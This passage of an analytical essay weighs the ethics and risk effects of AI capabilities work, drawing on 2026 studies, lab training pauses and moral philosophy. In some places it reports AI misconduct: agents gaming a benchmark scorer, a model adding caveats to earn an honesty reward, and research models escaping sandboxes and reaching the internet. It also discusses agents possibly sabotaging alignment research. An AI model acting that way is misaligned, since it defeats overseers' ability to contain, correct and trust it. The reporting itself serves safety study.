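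The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well partly by luck. The geometric mean makes this difference larger, because an untested idea that fails on one benchmark scores zero overall. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

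Chen and colleagues also limit their claim to faults that researchers can already measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the scoring itself.

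In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten faults, but the result suggests that an assistant doesn't have to be more capable than a model to help align it. Safety researchers may therefore be able to use their current assistants to help align the next generation of models.

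Opus 4.8 did far worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

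The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money for the model. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

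Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI agents had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the automated reviewers never accepted a draft either, so grader bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Existing agents can apparently speed up safety research where benchmarks capture the fault, but they can't yet replace people in deciding what to measure or when to start again. Research on a model that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending needs many such decisions. The argument for better assistants is stronger for this kind of research because current ones aren't good enough at it.

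*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which people use each generation of AI agents to work out how to align the next. The agents might sabotage the research or obviously fail to find a solution. Even if they do neither, they could make systematic errors on questions whose answers are hard to check. If neither people nor other agents notice these errors, people will wrongly believe that they have aligned the next generation. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be more convincing.

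Chen and colleagues' agents could presumably do capabilities research too, by running the same process with a benchmark of programming skill instead of honesty. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small language models train faster, and cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Automated research therefore increases entanglement, because a better research agent can speed up both safety and capabilities work, whichever it was developed for. RLHF similarly sped up capabilities work after its use spread beyond the alignment team.

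Safety and capabilities research may not gain equally from more capable models. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Suppose an assistant halves the time needed for any task that a computer can score, and doesn't help with other tasks. If scorable tasks make up 80% of capabilities research and 40% of safety research, a year of capabilities research would take about seven months, and a year of safety research nearly ten. Safety research would speed up but still fall further behind. These shares are invented, and a lab could compensate by giving its safety researchers most of the assistant's time. But managers make that decision, and the engineers who improve the assistant usually have no say in it.

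### The argument from serial time

Another expert in the 80,000 Hours survey agrees that some alignment work will become much easier once researchers have AGI, but thinks that people who wait for it are using up serial time. Serial time is the time a problem takes because its steps must follow one another, so extra researchers can't shorten it much. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If researchers need 100 three-day runs and must design each one using the results of the last, they need 300 days, no matter how many assistants they have.

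The expert imagines a problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it, in a world where somebody causes a catastrophe 5 years after AGI is invented. Researchers can do half the work in those 5 years, so they must do the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years at the slower rate. If AGI arrives 10 years from now, they finish just in time. If capabilities work brings AGI forward by a year, they do only 9/20 of the work beforehand and leave a twentieth of the problem unsolved. Each further year of acceleration leaves another twentieth unsolved.

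More generally, let A be the number of years the problem takes without AGI, B the number with it, and T the number left once AGI exists. Researchers then need A(1 − T/B) years of work before AGI, or none if T is at least B. The table keeps A at 20 and T at 5.

| Years the problem takes with AGI (B) | Years of earlier work needed |
|---|---|
| 20 (AGI doesn't help) | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
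| 5 or less | 0 |

If AGI cut the work to five years or less, researchers could do all of it afterwards and still finish in time, even if AGI arrived sooner. The argument therefore depends heavily on B, which nobody knows. For faults that benchmarks already capture, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that AI assistance can greatly shorten the work. Kirgis and colleagues' results don't support the same conclusion for open-ended problems, though they concern present models, not AGI.

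In terms of c and s, bringing AGI forward by a year makes c 12 months. Researchers lose a year of work that would have done 1/A of the job. Making up that work with AGI's help takes B/A years, which is half a year in the example, so they finish only six months sooner and s is 6 months. The general formula is s = c(1 − B/A), so s is smaller than c unless AGI solves the problem instantly. On these assumptions, the need for capable models partly entangles safety and capabilities, but capabilities work can't advance safety more than it advances capabilities.

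The example assumes that AGI arrives all at once, whereas real assistants improve gradually. It also treats T as fixed. If faster progress now means slower progress later, as in Christiano's argument about overhangs, T might grow and the conclusion could change. An extra year of T is valuable because researchers with AGI do a tenth of the work in a year, twice as much as they do without it. If governments and companies could hold off the catastrophe for ten years instead of five, researchers would need no head start. The expert doesn't expect them to, because people can't coordinate well enough to stop the most overoptimistic developer from going ahead. Someone more hopeful about coordination has less reason to oppose capabilities work now.

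The expert accepts some private capabilities research, but considers it clearly good only when it is an unavoidable result of the slowest steps of alignment research. The expert thinks few people can identify those steps, so it's hard to use this exception to justify a particular job.

### The training pauses of 2026

If safety research needed more capable models, a company that stopped training them would soon run out of useful safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026, which partly tests this prediction.

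After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff meanwhile isolated risky programs from the internet and from one another, attacked their own defences, and extended automatic monitoring to many more training runs and tests. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Before going ahead with the large run, OpenAI wanted smaller runs to confirm that the safeguards worked and provide more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security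 requirements in place.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents try to escape from their research environments, and some got out of sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security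 overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November the company thought that training frontier models responsibly meant cutting them off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also says that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

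Anthropic had begun to slow some of its work before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

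After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. The company said it needed time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or a better monitor was ready.

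Anthropic's next delay was longer. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company first wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as adding that no incident had caused the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

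Both companies still had faulty training tasks to repair, monitors to build and many security holes to close, and they could do this safety work with existing models. Anthropic's November decision is the most informative, because the company chose to spend six more weeks on preparation when no emergency required it.

The pauses also interrupted some safety research. Anthropic had to stop cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, which are a form of safety work. OpenAI kept many projects involving Astra on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, though it moved safety and alignment projects first. Researchers needed access to existing models, and a company can preserve that access while it delays more capable ones.

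A defender of the prerequisite argument can fairly reply that both companies had so much to do only because capable models had exposed the problems. OpenAI learned how weak its sandboxes were when its agents got out of them. Past capabilities work therefore had some value for safety, but this gives little reason to build the next model before dealing with the problems that the last one revealed.

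Much of the work the companies described was security and monitoring. A stronger sandbox makes a dangerous model easier to contain, but it doesn't change what the model would do if it escaped. Engineers could patch sandboxes for months without learning whether alignment research was held back by a lack of better models. The pauses were also partial and short. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and Anthropic kept its lower-risk environments open. Using the figures in the serial-time example, six weeks is enough for about 0.6% of the solution.

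The pauses also don't show how long a company would keep waiting if its rivals went ahead. Anews reported that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it asked for common standards. Many Anthropic employees had signed a letter calling for coordination, and the company wanted an industry-wide pacing mechanism that outsiders could verify.

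## Is building more capable AI wrong whatever its effects?

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab trains models to write better code. If she resigned, the lab would find an equally good replacement within a week and release its next model on the same day. Her c and s are both about zero, so we can't use evidence about benchmarks, RLHF or training pauses to decide whether she in particular is doing wrong. Some people would still say she is, and philosophers have worked out several arguments that could support them, mostly while thinking about bombers, chemists and motorists. None of these arguments depends on her changing the outcome, though nearly all of them depend on the technology being dangerous.

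### Imposing a risk without consent

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, thinks the technology his employer and its competitors are building has at least a 10% probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. The argument behind this view is that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent unless something special justifies it, and that frontier labs are doing this to everyone without such a justification. If both premises are true, the labs are acting wrongly even if all goes well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a very heavy transport unless someone reinforces it. If the people in charge don't reinforce it and the bridge happens to hold, most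 of us would still say they made the wrong decision.

The principle has to allow exceptions, because a strict ban on imposing risk would forbid almost everything. Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. If any probability counts, nobody may drive through a town. Requiring everyone's consent doesn't help, because any resident could then veto every driver. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. One sets a threshold of probability below which a risk violates no right, and the other lets people impose risks as long as they compensate the victims. The paper identifies serious practical problems with both, and argues that a right against risk is doubtful unless someone explains where the threshold lies.

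The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a more workable proposal. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, you and your neighbour endanger each other by driving, but you both benefit from being allowed to drive.

Aviation passes this test fairly easily. A man who lives under a flight path never agreed to have aircraft overhead, but he can fly too, and some of what he buys comes by air. Regulators can ground an unsafe model. Insurers pay the families of people killed in crashes, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify risky everyday activities. Investigators study each crash, so later aircraft are safer.

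If a superintelligent AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive compensation or investigate what happened. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than people could realistically repair. If we apply this principle to each victim separately, it seems to rule out aviation too, since nobody can repair a single passenger's death. The principle distinguishes the two cases better if we apply it to whole societies, because a society could recover from a plane crash but not from the death of all its members.

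Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests another distinction, between how probable a harm is and how abnormal it would be. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. Plane crashes are abnormal in this sense, because they call for an explanation such as a mechanic having skipped a check. A catastrophe caused by an AI system that nobody knew how to control might not be abnormal, because people who build something without an adequate plan for controlling it shouldn't be surprised if they can't control it.

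Some people also want to avoid large disasters more than the expected number of deaths would justify. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance that one person dies means 0.001 expected deaths, while a one-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die means 0.0005. Someone who minimises expected deaths must choose the second risk. Someone more averse to large disasters might reasonably choose the first, and she will object more strongly to AI than to aviation even where the expected deaths are equal.

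Supporters of AI development can reply that the people at risk also stand to gain. If more capable systems cured cancer, nearly everyone would benefit, and Hansson's exception might apply. This reply is persuasive if the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion, but much less so if it is one in ten. Carlsmith expects serious benefits but doesn't think they currently justify anyone building superintelligence. He thinks the only viable defence is that somebody else might build it anyway. He even suspects that a purely selfish person would do better to wait a few years for safety research, since the benefits would only be delayed. However, a person who will die of cancer next year would miss those benefits.

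The argument also doesn't cover all capabilities work. Carlsmith objects to building superintelligence with today's understanding of safety. An engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing drug doses may not expose anyone to extra risk. To extend the objection to her work, a critic would have to show that it makes a catastrophe more likely, which depends on how much safety and capabilities research overlap. An engineer whose job someone else would have filled could also reply that everyone would face the same risk if she had chosen another career.

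### Sharing in a wrong without changing it

About 8,000 Allied airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, still holds every airman accountable for the firestorm, because each intentionally took part in a collective act. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* quotes the phrase that a participant is accountable "independently of the actual difference I make". The same commentary adds that the airmen owe something that a person at home in Iowa does not, such as regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war. We would think badly of an airman who said he didn't care what happened because just as many people would have died without him.

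Lepora and Goodin (2013) propose a different test in *On Complicity and Compromise*. A person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that she knows contributes to another's wrongdoing. She needn't share the wrongdoer's purpose, and her contribution needn't be decisive. When four marksmen in a firing squad hit a man's heart at the same moment, no single shot makes the difference between life and death, but Lepora and Goodin count each shot as potentially essential because it would have mattered if the others had missed. They say the same of a back-up assassin whose colleague's first shot proves fatal.

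On either account, if a frontier lab does wrong by endangering everyone, an engineer who knowingly helps to train its models shares in the wrong, even though the lab could replace her. Some philosophers reject Kutz's view because they think nobody can be responsible for what they had no part in causing. That objection doesn't excuse the engineer, because her code helps to create the danger, just as each marksman's bullet helps to kill the victim.

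People can share in a wrong to very different degrees. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their framework, also mentions how close the contribution is to the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether the person made the plan or merely went along with it. In a 2023 forum discussion, a job seeker asked whether designing web pages at OpenAI would count as pushing capabilities, as research on GPT-5 plainly would. One person advised against even the web design job and recommended building applications of existing AI elsewhere. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, the web designer may well be complicit, but she is less to blame than the researcher and much less to blame than the executive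 who decided to train GPT-5.

The complicity argument assumes there is a wrong for the engineer to be complicit in. Unlike the Dresden firestorm, an AI catastrophe hasn't happened. A critic can answer that the wrong is imposing risk, which is happening now, but then the complicity argument can be no stronger than the argument about risk. It also matters which group we blame. Suppose one lab makes the world safer while the industry as a whole makes it more dangerous. Kutz's test depends on what people intend to take part in, and an engineer at that lab intends to take part in her employer's project, not its competitors' projects. If her employer's project reduces the danger, it is hard to say what she has done wrong.

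Even where an engineer is complicit, it may be right for her to go ahead. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to wrongdoing can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, as when aid workers compromise with a militia to reach the sick. Carlsmith reaches a similar view about AI labs. He grants that working for a harmful institution might have good effects and still violate a duty, but he has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows do nothing wrong by working at the labs. He doesn't set out the full argument, and the people he names work on safety, so his intuition offers little reassurance to someone who makes models better at programming.

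### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will continue without him and that the next candidate would pursue it with more enthusiasm.

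If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family needs the money and he will make the weapons more slowly than his rival would. Williams thought this was wrong because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and a theory on which George must set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans require it treats him as merely a way to produce good outcomes.

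The example answers the excuse, but it doesn't show that capabilities work is wrong. Williams's objection depends on what George believes about weapons, and an engineer who thinks AI will do enormous good doesn't betray a conviction by building it. A weapons laboratory also exists to produce means of killing people, while a programming assistant has plenty of innocent uses. And Williams didn't think that a person's convictions always outweigh the consequences. In his companion example, a captain is about to kill twenty prisoners but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot.

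Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but each bandit still leaves with a hundred beans and the village still goes hungry.

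Glover's bandit example shows what is wrong with saying that a contribution is too small to matter, since a hundred beans remain in the bowls if one bandit stays at home. Our engineer's excuse is different: if she refuses, a replacement will do the same work. How replaceable she is can be estimated, and the estimate matters to anyone who judges her by results. Someone who judges her by what she herself does can reject the excuse altogether, as Solzhenitsyn did when he said that lies might rule the world but not through him. Glover suspected that this attitude could become possessive, a concern for one's own virtue rather than for the people in danger. His suspicion seems fair when a refusal achieves nothing and the replacement is more reckless, but less fair if the refusal might encourage others to refuse.

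### Acting on a policy for everyone

If every lab says its rivals would build dangerous systems anyway, each is using the others as its excuse. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs, A and B, can each race or hold back. The table gives invented scores for how good each result is, first for A and then for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
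| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing, and the same is true of B. But if both race, they get 2 each, whereas they would get 3 each if both held back. The moral argument is that a lab should follow the policy it would want every lab in its position to follow. Both prefer 3 to 2, so by this argument both should hold back.

Some decision theorists reach a similar conclusion without appealing to duty. If two labs reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. Let q be the probability that B makes the same choice as A. Lab A's expected payoff is then 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, if it holds back, and 2q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 2q, if it races. Holding back is better if q is above 75%. Others reject this reasoning because A's choice doesn't cause B's, and racing is better for A whichever choice B has made.

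Carlsmith takes the policy argument seriously, but doesn't think it obliges Anthropic to shut down on its own. He says some competitors profess beliefs and intentions that suggest they would race even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their choices don't follow the reasoning of a cautious lab, so q is low for them. Against a rival that is certain to race, lab A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Carlsmith finds it less natural to tell Anthropic to follow the policy those competitors would adopt if they were wiser.

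Carlsmith's reply answers the claim that a lab must stop unconditionally, but not the case for stopping if the others verifiably stop too. He himself thinks Anthropic should be ready to join the right kind of agreement. His reply also depends on the scores in the table, in which a lab that holds back while its rival races does worse than one that races alongside it. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, as some opponents believe, then racing alongside a reckless rival gains nothing, and a lab may as well hold back in case the rival does the same. People who disagree about the policy argument may therefore be disagreeing about whether a careful developer could build superintelligence without killing everyone.

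The right policy for an individual engineer depends on whom she counts as being like her. If every engineer refused to build more capable AI, frontier labs would have to stop. If only those who worry about catastrophe refused, the labs would continue with engineers who don't worry about it, and an engineer who does might not want that policy.

### Harm intended and harm foreseen

Many people think it matters whether someone intends a harm or merely foresees it. Philosophers call this principle the doctrine of double effect, because one act can have both a good and a bad effect. In a standard version, someone may do an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, she intends only the good effect, the bad effect isn't her means to the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates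 this with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. Supporters of the doctrine condemn the terror bombing but may permit the tactical bombing if the target is valuable enough.

In 2023 Nate Soares, of MIRI, asked people to stop advancing the frontier of AI "by your own hands and for that direct purpose". He chose whom to ask by their purposes, and exempted alignment researchers who regret that their work sometimes advances capabilities too. But his reason for asking was the likely effect, since he expects AGI to kill everyone if it is built before anyone understands it. He wasn't claiming that capability is bad in itself, and he thinks people must build AGI eventually.

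The harm at issue is the catastrophe, which the capabilities researcher doesn't intend any more than the alignment researcher does. The request resembles an application of double effect, but it wrongly puts new capabilities in the place of dead civilians. If the capabilities researcher's model turned out to be perfectly safe, she would be delighted, just as the tactical bomber would be glad to learn that the houses around the factory were empty. The terror bomber would have to look for another target, because he intends to kill civilians.

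A critic could say that great capability and great danger are too close for anyone to intend one without intending the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about how close is too close. In a famous example of Jonathan Bennett's, a terror bomber claims that he only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, and that their actual deaths are a side effect. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended harm may turn out to be a harm that was only foreseen, accompanying a neutral effect that was intended. Nobody accepts the bomber's excuse. The capabilities researcher is in a better position, because her model can't do much damage unless other people, for example, release it before it is safe or fail to protect it from thieves. Closeness is a bigger problem for an engineer who trains a model to break into computers, since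 she can hardly call its ability to attack a hospital's network a side effect.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids the puzzle about closeness by asking whether the agent treats the victims as available for her purposes. The terror bomber uses the civilians, while the tactical bomber would do just as well if they weren't there. By this test the capabilities researcher resembles the tactical bomber, because she would do just as well without the people she endangers, at least where the danger is catastrophe.

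Under the doctrine of double effect, some alignment research comes out worse than capabilities work. When Anthropic trained a model in environments that rewarded cheating, to see how badly it would behave, it deliberately created a dangerous model as a means to its end, whereas a capabilities engineer only foresees that her model may be dangerous. The experiment is still easy to defend, since the danger stayed inside a simulation and nobody wanted any person to come to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. She intends to impose a risk, because the operation is her way of replacing a greater risk with a smaller one, but she doesn't intend the patient's death. The operation is justified because it reduces the patient's risk, and double effect adds nothing to that justification.

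Our judgements about intention may also depend on what we already think of the act. Suppose someone turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. Most people say that she foresaw the one death but didn't intend it. If she turned the trolley to spare a rare wildflower, people are more inclined to say that she intended the death, though it comes about in the same way. Similarly, someone who already disapproves of capabilities research may be too quick to say that the researchers intend the danger.

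T. M. Scanlon and others doubt that intentions ever determine whether an act is permissible. On their view, a bad intention shows a fault in how someone decided, but it doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong. This is plausible for research. If two engineers published the same training method on the same day, one to help alignment and the other to beat a competitor, it would be strange to tell only the second one to withdraw it.

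Soares's distinction probably does help predict how people will behave when their aims conflict. People who regret causing a harm tend to look for ways to cause less of it, and Michael Walzer argued that a combatant who foresees civilian deaths must accept extra risk to himself to reduce them. An alignment researcher who discovers that her method mainly speeds up training has a reason to drop it or keep it private, while a researcher who wanted faster training would count the same result as a success. This makes purpose a useful guide for giving advice, which was Soares's aim, but it does not make purpose the difference between right and wrong.

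Soares had explained in the discussion under his post that his request was for people whose aim is to advance capabilities. Someone objected that this made the request pointless, because every reader would count himself among the people who regret doing so. Another participant answered that many people consider advancing the frontier a benefit, and that any of them might come across the post. A researcher who claims the exemption because she regrets the spillover can check whether she has ever changed, delayed or withheld anything because of it. If she hasn't, her regret has had little effect on her work.

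### Can a better description excuse the work?

Entanglement between safety and capabilities seems to give the capabilities researcher a defense. If the two are orthogonal, her work adds to a danger, and only other benefits, such as new medicines, could excuse it. If they are convergent, she can describe the same work as making AI safe, so that safety is what she is doing rather than a lucky by-product.

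Whether an act is permissible can depend on the facts that make a description of it true, but not on the description itself. A terror bomber can truthfully say that he is trying to shorten the war, and this doesn't make the bombing permissible. Cutting off someone's leg is normally a terrible thing to do, but a surgeon may do it if the patient would otherwise die of an infection. That fact justifies the amputation, whether or not we call it surgery. If the leg were healthy, the amputation would be wrong, and calling it life-saving would make things worse.

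So the researcher needs evidence that her project makes AI safer, not just a definition of capability that includes safety. How it makes AI safer also matters. If a training method makes a model both more reliable and more useful, the good effect comes directly from the work, as double effect requires. But suppose she expects safety to improve only because her model will cause a small disaster that frightens governments into regulating AI. She would then be using people's suffering as a means, which is wrong under double effect even if the plan does more good than harm, whereas someone who judges plans only by their total effects would have to consider it.

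Convergence would also weaken the argument from risk, but it wouldn't fully answer it. Patients expect a surgeon to ask before she operates, even when the operation lowers their risk of dying. Nobody has asked most of the people whom advanced AI might kill. If a company could show that its next model would probably make these people safer, they would have much less to complain about, but they could still object that the company alone had made the decision.

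This objection depends on what is being built and under what conditions, so "intrinsically harmful" is the wrong name for it. It doesn't apply to a better chess program, however capable, and it would no longer apply to superintelligence if developers learned to build it safely and had proper authority to do so. It supports a default against advancing frontier capabilities under present conditions, and that default can bind even an engineer whose employer could replace her tomorrow. Her employer could meet part of the objection by giving an elected government the power to forbid the next large training run, as governments can already ground an aircraft, though people in other countries would still have no say.

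## If effects decide, how does the answer change with entanglement?

Someone who judges capabilities work only by its effects can set aside objections about consent and complicity and ask whether a project makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose the project advances capabilities by c months and safety by s months. If each month of faster capabilities adds h percentage points of risk and each month of safety progress removes g, the project changes the risk by h·c − g·s. It leaves the risk unchanged when s/c = h/g.

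Suppose h and g are both 0.1 points, and an engineer brings capabilities forward by 0.02 months, or about 15 hours. All these numbers are invented. The table shows how her effect on the risk changes as more of her work spills over into safety. It also shows how the effect of a colleague who advances safety by 0.02 months changes as more of his work spills over into capabilities.

| Spillover into the other field (months) | Her capabilities project (points of risk) | His safety project (points of risk) |
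|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| 0.01 | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | −0.001 | +0.001 |

An increase of 0.002 percentage points is one extra chance in 50,000. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that amounts to 160,000 expected deaths. The figure is no more reliable than the invented value of h, but it shows why people who reason this way care about very small contributions.

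If h equals g, full convergence makes capabilities work neutral for risk. An engineer who says that safety and capabilities are the same problem has therefore shown at most that her work does no harm. To show that it makes the world safer, she would have to show that s is larger than c.

The choice between the two jobs also matters less as the problems converge. In the first row, his project is 0.004 points better than hers, and in the third they are equally good. One respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey says that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because that choice buys time and speeds up alignment. That is true in the first row. But the respondent also thinks that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, while the reverse is rarely true. If so, her project belongs in the first row and his perhaps in the second,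 and the difference is 0.003 points.

A safety researcher can end up in the bottom row if much alignment work mainly hastens catastrophe, as Nielsen fears. *Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk* calls this an "alignment dilemma", because people may have no chance of building safe systems without such work.

### What a month is worth

Setting h equal to g is a reasonable starting point if the risk depends only on how long dangerous systems exist before the methods for making them safe. In that case, bringing the systems forward by a month does as much harm as bringing the methods forward by a month does good.

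But governments need time too, and a safety method that arrives early doesn't give them any. That makes h larger than g. If h is 0.15 and g is 0.1, the break-even ratio is 1.5, and even a fully convergent capabilities project adds 0.001 points. Another respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey says that if AGI comes sooner, fewer organisations may be able to build it at the critical time, which is an effect in the opposite direction. The respondent also expects geopolitics to change during a delay, but can't tell whether for better or worse.

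The value of g depends on what developers do with safer systems. Suppose they launch as soon as they think the risk of catastrophe is down to 5%. A month of safety progress then lets them launch a month earlier at the same 5%, so g is zero. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Safety progress also reduces the risk very little if the safety problem is nearly solved, or so far from solved that another month makes no difference.

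### Replaceability

If the engineer turns the project down, somebody else may do it. Let c′ and s′ be what her replacement would achieve. Her own effect is then h(c − c′) − g(s − s′), which is zero if the replacement would do identical work. If the lab has a 90% chance of finding such a person, and the work otherwise wouldn't happen, her expected effect in the orthogonal case falls from +0.002 to +0.0002 points, which is still an increase in risk.

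The sign of her effect on risk changes only if her replacement would work differently. Suppose her c is 0.02 and her s is 0.01, while her replacement's would be 0.03 and 0.01. Her project adds 0.001 points of risk and his would have added 0.002, so taking the job lowers the risk by 0.001 points. But labs try to hire whoever will advance capabilities most, so she is more likely to differ from the runner-up by being better at the job, which makes her effect on risk worse.

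If the runner-up for her job goes to a rival lab and does similar work there, the field has still gained a person, and her decision has mostly changed who works where. Replaceability reduces her effect only to the extent that the people she displaces leave capabilities research or never enter it.

The effect of a discovery depends on how soon someone else would have made it. *Project Proposal*, a forum post from the time of GPT-2, says that the best argument for not worrying about capabilities is that somebody else will probably do the same thing within about six months. The post's author had passed up ambitious capabilities projects and always saw other people carry them out soon afterwards. If a training method speeds up the whole field by 5% and others would have found it six months later, its discoverer has advanced capabilities by 5% of six months, or about nine days. If others would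 have needed ten years, the advance is six months.

That author mostly agrees with the argument but worries that researchers accept it because they want to continue their work. The author knew of no thorough study of the question, so he or she proposes that one to four people spend up to two years on one.

### How much can one person change?

A respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey tried to estimate how much one person contributes to capabilities progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher increases the field by 1/6,000. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, that researcher advances capabilities in a year by 12/6,000 of a month, or about an hour and a half. At that rate, it would take her ten years to advance capabilities by the 0.02 months in the table. The respondent concludes that the benefits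 of having people who worry about AI in many parts of the field are likely to be much larger.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, counts differently, putting the number of researchers at plausibly 100,000 in capabilities and 300 in alignment. At those numbers, one more researcher working for a year would advance capabilities by about five minutes, or alignment by more than a day. This is the usual argument that safety is neglected, and it relies on an extra person counting for more in a small field.

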